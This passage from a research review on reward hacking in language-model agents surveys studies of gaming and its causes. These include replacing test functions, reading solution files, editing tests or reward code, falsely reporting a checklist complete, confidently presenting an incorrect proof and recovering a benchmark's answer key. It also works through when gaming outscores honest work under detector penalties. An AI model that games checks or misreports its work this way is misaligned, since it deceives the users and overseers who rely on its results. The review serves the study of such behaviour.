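Training on near-copies of the test situations left most of the misbehaviour in place when the examples gave no reasons. The advice examples covered none of those situations. In them, a user faces a dilemma and the model discusses what to do, without using tools or having to act. Coverage was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary in these experiments, and the quality of the reasoning mattered more. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how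 Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat-style training did not carry over fully to agentic tasks, but the advice did, so the chat format alone cannot explain their result. Kutasov and colleagues found further signs that the advice had taught something general. Training on it led to a better score on a broader automated assessment of behaviour than training on either set of near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

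However, blackmail in a fictional office is very different from rigging a test. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn to game in environments that reward it. They also do not report results by length of run. A general value could persist through hundreds of steps of failure, but the model would still have to recognise that the value applies to each workaround.

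### Penalties during reinforcement learning

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, directly against gaming in three environments, running each experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran the tests, and without a penalty it learned to game in all ten runs. The researchers then penalised responses flagged by a detector, either a language-model judge or a probe that read the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in gaming because the model learned shortcuts that the detector missed.

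Simulated detectors that erred at random in 10% or 30% of cases worked at least as well as real detectors of similar or greater accuracy, because the model could find no pattern in their errors to exploit. Improving the real detectors also helped. In a medical chat environment, the model could game by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Changes that included more sensitive detectors and easier problems reduced this gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing environment, an improved judge reduced gaming by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9.

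The scoring in the coding environment suggests why a penalty might fail in difficult situations late in a run. Code that passes earns 3.5 points, including half a point for compiling, and a flagged response loses 3. If the detector is right 90% of the time, gaming earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. If the model solves 35% of the problems, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, where the last term covers honest code that is wrongly flagged. With the same scoring, gaming earns more on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. An agent that has already failed for hours is probably working on such a problem.

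Easier problems made gaming less common. Even without a detector, the model learned to game in only 60% of repetitions on the easiest set. But a developer who relies on easier problems gives the model less practice at staying honest when its attempts keep failing.

### The missing measurement

Each episode in Wong and colleagues' environments is a single response, so there are no late states in which to test the result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes closer to a long run by training against gaming in conversations of several turns. A judge checks every reply, but the paper does not report results by turn. The training also penalises each kind of gaming only once per conversation, so after the model has used a trick, the penalty does little to discourage repeating it.

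A search of research papers from 2026 found no study that trains a model against gaming and then measures how often it takes shortcuts at different points in long runs. This is the main gap in the evidence. If training teaches a general value against gaming, the rate of shortcuts for the same opportunity should stay roughly level throughout a run. If it teaches a habit that depends on context, the rate should change as the context becomes less like the training episodes or more like episodes in which gaming was rewarded. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have tested most alignment methods on fairly short tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents another method against gaming and leaves runs of many turns to future work.

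The closest data on timing come from the Wordle runs of Roth and colleagues. But those models had no reported training against gaming, and when they first took shortcuts depended partly on how long they took to find the answers.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety rule given many turns earlier. GPT-5.5 did so at a rate of 11.5%. The rule was an instruction, not a trained disposition, but the paper also proves a result that applies to any per-step risk. If the risks at each step add up to a total that grows without limit, a violation is certain to happen eventually. For example, a model whose risk at step t is 1/(t + 1) has only a 1 in 2,001 chance of a clean record after 2,000 steps, even though its risk falls throughout. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)², that chance never drops below one half. Training that makes late shortcuts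 rarer may therefore still not make long runs safe if the risk falls too slowly.

Long runs do not always make behaviour worse. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated year of trading between language-model agents. The odds of a misaligned message fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, although the researchers had expected them to rise. The odds fell by a similar amount within individual agents' runs, so the decline cannot be fully explained by badly behaved agents going bankrupt and dropping out.

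## How repeated failure affects the willingness to take shortcuts

People often cheat when they are falling short of a goal. A model trained on human writing may have learned the same pattern, so repeated failure during a long run may put it under something like pressure. A simpler explanation is that each failure is evidence that honest work will not pass the tests, and a model trying to pass them will take a shortcut once it has enough of that evidence. A developer could reduce the pressure by changing how the model responds to failure, but a model that has correctly concluded that it cannot succeed needs an honest way to stop.

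### The "desperate" vector

The most detailed evidence for pressure comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal patterns that correspond to emotions. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each one. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, each word had 1,200 stories. The researchers then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token, and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is a simple difference:

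"desperate" vector = average activations over the "desperate" stories − average activations over all the emotions.

Some of this difference could reflect things other than emotion. The researchers therefore took the main directions that together explained half of the variation in activations across emotionally neutral transcripts, and removed them from every vector. They could then measure how strongly each emotion's vector was active at any token. In one check, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the prompts differed only in the dose. As the dose became dangerous, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

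The researchers then tracked the "desperate" vector during a task with an impossible requirement. The model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers, and one test allowed 0.0001 seconds for 100,000 numbers. Python's built-in function, already close to the fastest option, took about 0.0005 seconds. However, the test lists were all evenly spaced sequences, which a formula can sum almost instantly. In one run that used this shortcut, the model checked only the first ten numbers before applying the formula, so its function would return wrong sums, without an error, for lists that broke the pattern after that point.

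In a transcript that ended in gaming, activation of the "desperate" vector stayed low while the model read the task and tried a built-in function. It rose after this first attempt failed, rose further during the second as the model complained about the time limit, and stayed high during the third, when the model thought of a formula. It dropped when the tests passed, rose partway again while the model checked its result, and dropped again at the end.

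A single transcript cannot show that the pattern caused the gaming, so the researchers steered the model on seven impossible coding tasks by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting it as the model worked. They expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the activations' usual size. The model gamed about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% when they added it at the same strength. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with about 65% gaming when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it. On the summing task, the unsteered model gamed in 30% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 100%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero.

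Reducing "calm" and increasing "desperate" both led to more gaming. The model wrote in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat when "calm" was reduced, but its reasoning could read as composed and methodical when "desperate" was increased. Someone who searches the log of a long run for signs of frustration could therefore miss the increase in gaming.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gives two examples in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it. In the first, the model had to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. The "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed and stayed high while the model said it was giving up and then kept going. The vector fell when the model settled on a trivial case with the free variables set to zero. The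 model reworked this version 56 times, and "desperate" spiked again when it briefly doubted the approach. It then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

In the second example, the model tried 847 times to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output. The "frustrated" vector peaked within the first dozen or so commands, while "desperate" built up gradually and then fluctuated. The model tried to get results out through file names, network ports and internet address lookups, and labelled one piece of code a "desperate hack". Although hundreds of failures had activated the "desperate" vector, the model did not invent an answer and finally apologised that it could not give one. Anthropic chose both examples to illustrate the pattern, so they do not show how often failure leads to gaming.

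### Why the pressure has to be rebuilt at each step

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors are mostly local, reflecting the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If the model stops to write a story, for example, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's afterwards. So although these rising curves suggest a mood that the model carries from one step to the next, they may not reflect one.

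The researchers also looked for a longer-lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion from the model's activations, using dialogues in which the emotion was openly expressed, hidden or irrelevant to the topic. It chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting state exists, the model either represents it in a more complicated form or keeps it implicitly in the stored results for earlier tokens, which it can look up when needed.

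Those stored results are computed from the context, so the model has to rebuild any pressure at each step from the text it can read. If an agent has failed 40 times and compaction leaves those failures out of the summary, the pressure they caused should disappear, though some should return if the summary mentions them. A fresh copy of the model given the same context should be under the same pressure, even though it made none of the failed attempts.

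Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Bad* that a single sentence about failure can affect a model's willingness to take shortcuts. They had three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, each write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. The instructions ruled out emotional words and direct statements of how the task was going, and none of the stories involved gaming. The researchers then took the difference in average activations between the two sets of stories as a direction, which they call "task badness".

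In one experiment, the models saw a failed test, followed by a sentence saying that the fix had now failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. The models had not made the earlier attempts themselves. Task badness rose with N until about ten failures, then levelled off. Increasing M had no comparable effect, so the models were not simply responding to larger numbers.

If gaming follows the same curve, most of the drift from failure should occur within about the first ten failures, so a fairly short test could detect it. But the "desperate" vector in Mythos Preview kept rising for much longer, so the effect of real failures may not level off that soon in every model.

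Long runs can also create pressure even when no tests fail. In one coding session, the "desperate" vector in Sonnet 4.5 rose when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work left. A harness that reports the remaining budget may add to this pressure late in a run.

### Harder games and threatening prompts

Roth and colleagues tested whether difficulty and threats increase gaming. They built their environments from TextArena, a collection of text games, and gave the model a simulated file system alongside each game. In single-player games, the file system held a file with the solution, the game's source code with a deliberate bug, or both. Software recorded whether the model read the solution or exploited the bug. This makes the count reliable, although it also includes cases where the model opens the solution file out of curiosity.

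One study varied the difficulty of three games. The number of guesses allowed in Wordle fell from six to two, the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi rose from three to seven, and the number of shuffling moves in a sliding-tile puzzle rose from 5 to 50. Five models each played every game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for 750 runs in all. The gaming rate rose with difficulty for most of the models and games.

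Each run was a single game, unlike the ten-game Wordle runs described earlier, so the model faced the difficulty from the start rather than after a long record of failures. In a published transcript of the hardest version of Wordle, the model read that it would get only two attempts, then found the bug and opened the answer file before making its first guess. Expecting a task to be difficult can therefore lead a model to game it before it has failed at all.

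Models also gamed less when the Wordle solution was harder to reach, either hidden deeper in the file system or encrypted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt said where it was, and never did when they had to find it themselves. This fits an agent that compares the effort of the shortcut with that of the honest route. Both sides of that comparison can change during a long run, since failures make the honest route look harder and exploration makes shortcuts easier to find.

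Threats hardly changed how often the models gamed. The mildest prompts only asked the model to win, stronger ones promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and the most extreme said that the model would be replaced if it lost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gamed less under higher stress. With 30 runs per model at each stress level, the standard error can be as large as nine percentage points, so chance may explain part of the decline. Threats may also make the situation look like a test, which would fit peralice's finding that Fable 5.2 gamed far less when told that it was in a benchmark. In either case, pressure from failure does not seem to work like pressure from a threat. Prompts that explicitly forbade hacks lowered the rate in all five models but did not eliminate gaming.

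### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured gaming on tasks where honest success is impossible. They took 103 contest problems and 349 problems from real software projects, and made two impossible versions of each. In one, they changed the expected result of a single test so that it contradicted the written specification. In the other, they added a copy of a test with a different expected result, so no ordinary program could pass both. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Any agent that passed must have violated the specification, so the pass rate was also the gaming rate.

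OpenAI's GPT-5 gamed on 76% of the software problems with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong test. On contest problems with contradictory tests, its rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest. Stricter wording had less effect on the software problems, where it lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

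Zhong and colleagues compared agents that could submit once with agents that could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. On software problems with contradictory tests, the average gaming rate across models rose from 33% with one submission to 38% with up to ten. They suggest that models become more inclined to game after honest attempts fail, but extra submissions also give an agent more opportunities to game, including the chance to repair a shortcut that did not work the first time. If every submission had carried an independent 33% risk of gaming, about 98% of the runs with ten submissions would have ended in gaming. Instead, the extra attempts changed the outcome in roughly 7% of the runs that would otherwise have involved no gaming. Most of the gaming therefore depended on the model and the task, and repeated rejection added little.

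Giving agents an honest way to stop had a much larger effect. The standard prompt told them to stop if a test was flawed, but the harness kept returning failed submissions until they had used up their turns. In another version, agents could end the run immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. On the software problems with contradictory tests, this option lowered gaming from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so the lack of such an option explains only some models' gaming. Part of the reduction may also come from shorter runs, which give agents fewer chances to game.

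In ImpossibleBench, models gamed the impossible version of a software problem more often when the original problem was easier, which is the opposite of the effect that Roth and colleagues found. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut takes more work in a complicated project, because the agent still has to understand the code. The two results are compatible if models compare the effort of honest work with the effort of a shortcut. In the games, a harder puzzle took more effort to solve honestly, while the answer file stayed just as easy to read. In ImpossibleBench, honest work could not succeed at any difficulty, so a harder problem only made the shortcut harder.

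Newer models have superseded all eight that Zhong and colleagues tested: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3-Coder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the successor to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 has since followed. Some later models also game impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a set of unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview gamed them 37.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.0% of the time. A prompt that discouraged gaming lowered the rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

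### Failure as evidence

A simple calculation shows how much a model could learn from failure alone. Suppose an agent is initially 90% sure that it can solve a problem honestly, and that each attempt at a solvable problem has a 30% chance of passing. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the problem is solvable as

0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1).

This probability is about 60% after five failures and 20% after ten. The chance that the next attempt will pass is 0.3 times this probability, so it falls from 27% at the start to 18% after five failures and 6% after ten. Under Wong and colleagues' scoring, gaming scored better when the chance of passing was below 20%, so an agent that chose only by that score would switch to gaming after its fifth failure, without any change in its internal pressure.

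This would still count as drift. It would also mean the training had failed, since a model with a firm disposition against gaming should report that a task is impossible instead of faking a solution.

Impossible tasks help separate the effect of evidence from that of pressure, because once a model has recognised that the tests contradict each other, another failure gives it little new information. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used this approach with Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench. In 48 runs with gaming, task badness, measured as a percentage of activation size, rose from 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In 48 runs without gaming, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the model took the shortcut, task badness fell close to the level seen on solvable tasks, while in the runs without gaming it remained high to the end.

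They then steered the model on a task that it normally gamed in 97% of runs. Subtracting task badness at strengths of 0.125 and 0.25 lowered the rate to 83% and 39%. At both strengths, the model still always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Whether the model games therefore depends on more than recognising that honest success is impossible.

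Stronger steering, at a strength of 0.5, reduced the rate of gaming to zero, but this was because the model no longer registered that the tests had failed. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that they had passed, even immediately after a message that they had failed.

Steering may also exaggerate what happens in ordinary runs. The natural rise in task badness before gaming was about a tenth as large as a steering strength of 0.25. On a second task, adding task badness at a strength of 0.125 raised gaming from 41% to 75%. If the effect is proportional, a rise of the natural size would add about six percentage points. There is also no level at which gaming becomes inevitable, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs gamed.

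A weaker form of the evidence-based explanation is also possible. Task badness might encode an estimate of whether another attempt is worthwhile, rather than whether the tests can be satisfied. Subtracting a direction for desperation or one for task impossibility reduced gaming less than subtracting task badness did. A simple belief about impossibility is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this result does not rule out every kind of estimate.

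The pattern also varied between models. On programming problems that could be solved honestly, the researchers gave the models a function that returned the answer but forbade them to use it. After 23 failures on one problem, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned that it could not solve it and might cheat by calling the function. Task badness in this model was high throughout its gaming runs and equally high in runs that failed honestly, so it did not distinguish the two. In Gemma-4-31B, task badness rose before gaming on ImpossibleBench but not in a set of business tasks, where most gaming came after no more than one rejection.

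*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested newer models on 20 short Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Some prompts described repeated failure, some threatened a shutdown and some did neither. Across 600 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never gamed the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Neither kind of pressure had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The three models that gamed the tests recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of runs, but clearly disclosed it in their final reports in only 27%.

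The original instructions told agents to follow the specification but also stated that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models gamed in any of the 280 runs, half of which still described repeated failure. Much of the gaming on these tasks therefore depended on uncertainty about which instruction mattered more. Adding such a sentence may not work as well on larger projects, since GPT-5 gamed over half of the contradictory software problems in ImpossibleBench despite strict instructions.

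Telling a model that it has failed may also have a different effect from letting it fail. Ozer and Nti used a questionnaire about money to measure how steeply models discounted delayed payments. A sentence mentioning pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the models had already answered without pressure. The models may have taken the follow-up as a cue to answer differently. A test that introduces pressure halfway through a run could mistake this kind of response for drift.

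A cleaner experiment would use failures that carry no information about the task, such as server outages. One group of agents would experience 40 outages and another two, and then both would get the same solvable problem with the same shortcut available. More gaming in the first group would be strong evidence that pressure increases gaming, particularly if a neutral history of the same length did not. None of these studies made that comparison. The closest case is the broken tool in the Mythos Preview example, where 847 such failures raised the activation of the "desperate" vector, but the model ended by apologizing.

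## How feedback during a run steers a model toward what scores

Repeated failure may make a model more willing to take a shortcut, and scores can show it which shortcut will work. An agent that submits several versions of its work and sees each score can infer what the grader rewards and write the next version to match. If the grader rewards something other than good work, the agent may learn to produce that instead, even though its weights don't change.

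### Learning from scores with fixed weights

Suppose a coding agent submits a program with one function unfinished, and every test passes. Before submitting, the agent put the chance that the tests covered this function at 50%, and tests that covered it would miss the gap only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now be about 95% sure that no test covers the function. The submission and its result stay in the context, so at every later step the agent can see that leaving the function unfinished did not make any test fail.

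The agent has learned from one undeserved success that the tests skip the function, which 40 failures might not have taught it. This lesson easily survives compaction, because one line in the summary can record all of it.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed that language models can improve in this way. They gave a model a task, attached a number labelled "Reward" to its response, and then set the same task again with all the earlier responses and rewards in the prompt. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. Its answers improved over repeated attempts, even though the rewards came from the model's own evaluation. Across the study, performance was worse when the researchers left out the rewards or kept less of the history. The researchers also prompted the model to try something new or build on its best attempts, so they supplied part of the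 strategy.

The same process can therefore improve honest work. It leads to gaming only when a higher score and better work come apart.

Scores can also produce gaming when the model learns nothing from them, as in the compiler searches, where a separate program kept the best-scoring candidate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such selection methods, true quality inevitably rises at first and then falls as selection becomes stronger. To show that feedback has changed the model's behaviour, an experiment has to put the scores in the model's context and compare its next attempt with one made without them.

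### The experiments of 2024

In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement, using simulated people instead of real readers. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity. The harm was a side effect. Toxic tweets may really be more engaging, so the score could have measured engagement accurately.

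Jane Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether a score could diverge from the quality it was meant to measure. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. The judge gave feedback and a score from 1 to 10, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three human annotators rated each version by the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions. The judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

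The score inflation depended on the judge having read the earlier drafts and feedback. A fresh copy of the judge, which saw only the current essay, gave scores close to the human ones, so the essays had not acquired some feature that GPT-3.5 always overrates. The inflation grew when both roles could see three earlier rounds instead of one, and became statistically insignificant when one role could see more rounds than the other. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. In a long agent run, a reviewer that reads the same growing record as the agent could become too lenient for the same reason.

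McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested more directly whether feedback leads a model to game its score. In one task, a user asked the model to check whether everyone had completed a checklist before an expensive experiment and to record the answer in a file. Some items, assigned to the model itself, were unfinished. An honest report scored −1, and a false claim that the list was complete scored 1. When the model scored low, the researchers showed it the score, asked it to reflect on how to improve, and let it try again with its earlier attempts in context.

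On the harder version of this task, GPT-4o-mini never gamed in 10,240 single attempts but did in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. For the other three models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the share of runs with gaming rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

Extra attempts alone cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's result. Finding no gaming in 10,240 attempts puts the true rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, and at that rate, ten independent attempts would lead to gaming in at most 0.3% of runs. The model must have drifted, with something in the context making gaming more likely in later attempts.

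The cause of the drift is less clear. The models may have learned from the score what was rewarded, but the researchers also asked them to look for improvements, and an honest report could never score well. A model might reasonably have concluded that it had misunderstood the request. The study did not test reflection without a score, or a low score without a request to reflect. Not every false report came from a plan to deceive, since some models tried to finish the remaining items even though the prompt had told them it was too late.

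In the most serious task, a model could raise its score only by editing the code that computed its reward, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did so after reflection alone. McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts it had found through reflection. In two of three repetitions, the trained model very occasionally edited its reward code on a first attempt, without any feedback. If a developer trains on a run, a shortcut the model discovered in it can thus become part of the model's weights. Training on successes from single attempts never led the model to edit its reward code, but two of its three repetitions stopped early because the model had produced too few successes to train on.

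### What later work adds

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied incorrect feedback. The researchers took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that a correct program would fail both. Six models wrote a program, saw one failed test and revised, for up to eight rounds. Hidden tests without errors measured whether the programs worked.

All six models got worse. For most, the largest drop came in the first revision, when they abandoned correct programs to satisfy a wrong test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept declining over later rounds, although it improved from round to round when the tests were correct. GPT-5 changed its program to fit the latest test and often reverted the change when a correct test contradicted it.

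For most models, 40–70% of the errors came from reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test made sense, while hard-coded answers were relatively rare. Much of this was therefore the result of models being misled about the task rather than gaming it. Even so, the result shows how quickly a model can come to follow feedback instead of the original specification. A model given a wrong test can, without ever deciding to cheat, write a program that scores well but fails the user.

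Training affected the clearer cases of gaming too. In Qwen3 8B, Chen and colleagues counted 73 instances of hard-coding before reinforcement learning on coding problems and 435 afterwards. When they added examples with wrong feedback to the training, they counted 15. Although this training covered only three rounds, the share of problems solved with it rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, while without it the share fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. Eight revisions is still a short run, and these percentages measure working programs rather than shortcuts at each round. The training also made the model slower to accept feedback on harder problems and slightly worse on a separate coding benchmark.

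The evidence on stronger models is mixed. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that more capable models discovered the shortcut after fewer reflections and took it more often. In the essay experiment, however, GPT-4's scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's. Both results may hold because errors of judgement, which better models make less often, inflated the essay scores, while gaming the checklist required working out what the grader would reward. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed gaming on five agent benchmarks generally increased with successive releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But some of the increase may reflect easier access to answers, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the internet or a project's history.

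A model that understands its grader better need not game it more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures separately how well a model predicts what a grader will accept and whether it exploits that knowledge. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences appeared to improve prediction, while safety behaviour partly suppressed exploitation. Feedback during a run could likewise teach a model which shortcut would work while a trained disposition kept the model from using it.

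### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered two of them by recovering the benchmark's protected answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model began with a long, honest search. In one case it processed about 30 million tokens and searched in twelve languages.

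After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to analyse the question itself, which was so specific that it seemed contrived, and suspected that it came from a benchmark. It went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then looked for the answers. This worked in two cases. In one, the model confirmed the recovered answer with an ordinary search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. It tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed for technical reasons. On four questions, looking for the benchmark replaced the original search entirely, and the model never gave a usable answer.

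Opus 4.6 inferred from the wording of the question and the failure of ordinary searches that a grader and an answer key probably existed, whereas the models in the checklist task learned from a series of scores.

The Decoder gives rates of 0.87% for teams of agents and 0.24% for single agents, which match the 11 and 3 "unintended solutions" that Anthropic lists in the model's system card. Only two solutions came from the answer key, so most of the 14 must have come about in other ways, such as finding an answer that had leaked onto the web. The rates therefore do not show that teams were more inclined to look for the key. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model answered eight correctly, so it could solve most of them honestly.

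In the team set-up described in the system card, a coordinating agent delegated the searches to other agents, and a summary replaced the coordinator's context whenever it reached 50,000 tokens. The coordinator therefore could not have had hundreds of full searches in its context when it changed course. If the failures prompted the change, a condensed record of them was probably enough.

Anthropic does not regard the episode as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. Looking for the answer key was still gaming, since BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model can find information. But with no rule against it, the model may have done this without any disposition weakening.

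### Late discovery or drift

The published account of Opus 4.6's run fits both late discovery and drift. The model might have gone for the answer key at its first step if it had known the key was there, or it might have become willing to use the key only after its searches failed. The wording of the question was in the context from the beginning, but each failed search made it more likely that the question was artificial. The failures could therefore have led the model to discover the key without affecting its willingness to exploit it.

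Telling the model about the exploit at the start would help separate these explanations. A tester would give fresh copies of Opus 4.6 the questions on which it went looking for the key, and tell them at the outset that the question comes from BrowseComp and that the key is within reach. Other copies would get the same message after continuing from a stored record of hundreds of failed searches. If both groups went for the key equally often, that would point to late discovery. If the second group did so more often, that would point to drift. With true rates of 10% and 30%, a test with about 60 runs in each group would detect the difference four times out of five.

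The sentence should neither permit nor forbid using the key. It would also tell the model that it was being tested, which can change behaviour by itself, as peralice found with Fable 5.2. Both groups would be told this, but a model that has already begun to suspect a test might react to it less. The same comparison would help with the checklist task, where a researcher could tell GPT-4o-mini before its first attempt that an honest report scores −1.

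The nearest existing evidence comes from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026). It placed a folder with the solution and the hidden tests in the file system of 89 command-line tasks and used software to record any access to those files. Without a warning, five models opened the files in 23% to 48% of runs. Under a mild warning not to exploit weaknesses, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues examined, where agents often had to find a weakness themselves, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through. Agents thus tend to use a shortcut early when it is easy to find, as the discovery explanation predicts.

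But the comparison is rough. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 52 of the 113 runs with gaming under the mild warning, so the early timing may mostly reflect that model's behavior. Zheng and colleagues' collection also includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited.

One run suggests that discovering a shortcut does not always fully explain why a model takes it. Claude Opus 5 was trying to recover the password of an encrypted file, under an instruction not to exploit any information leak. It started an honest attempt, estimated that this would take hours, and only then opened the reference solution. It justified this by distinguishing the solution's method from the answer itself. The model seems to have already known about the solution and turned to it when it expected honest work to be slow.

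The more detailed prompts in this study cannot serve as the disclosure at step one, because each also forbade the shortcut. When the prompt named the folder and told the models not to read it, four of the five opened it in less than 5% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 16%. That drop could hide any increase that came from knowing where the answers were. The missing test would give some agents a prompt at the start that describes the folder without forbidding its use, and give others the same prompt after a long series of failures.

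## How a model's earlier actions shape its later ones

When an agent hard-codes an answer and the tests pass, it gets evidence that the grader doesn't catch hard-coding. The shortcut also stays in its context as an example of how it behaves, which could make another shortcut more likely. Developers first train language models to continue text, and in human writing, someone who takes one shortcut often takes others. The model might therefore continue a log that contains a shortcut as if it were written by someone who tends to take them.

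### Why a model might copy itself

Suppose a model treats its log as the work of an unknown author who is either honest or prone to gaming. At the start, it puts the chance that the author is prone to gaming at 10%. Such an author would take an available shortcut half the time, and an honest one would take it 1% of the time. The model acts by predicting the author's next move, so its chance of taking the first shortcut is

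0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%.

If the model takes the shortcut, the probability that the log's author is prone to gaming rises, by Bayes' rule, from 10% to 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%. The chance of a shortcut at the next opportunity rises to about 43%, although only the log has changed. By contrast, a model that has passed up ten opportunities has only about a 1% chance of taking the next one. Copying can therefore make a model drift towards gaming or away from it, depending on how the run begins.

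*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why a model is wrong to treat its own actions as evidence about the world in the way it would treat an expert's. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict the expert from recordings. The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. It treats this choice as if the expert had made it and becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the chance is still one half.

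In general, let θ be a fact that the model can't see, a its action and o what it observes afterwards. A model that treats its own action as evidence computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle term belongs there if someone who knew θ chose the action. If the model chose it without knowing θ, the correct formula leaves that term out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

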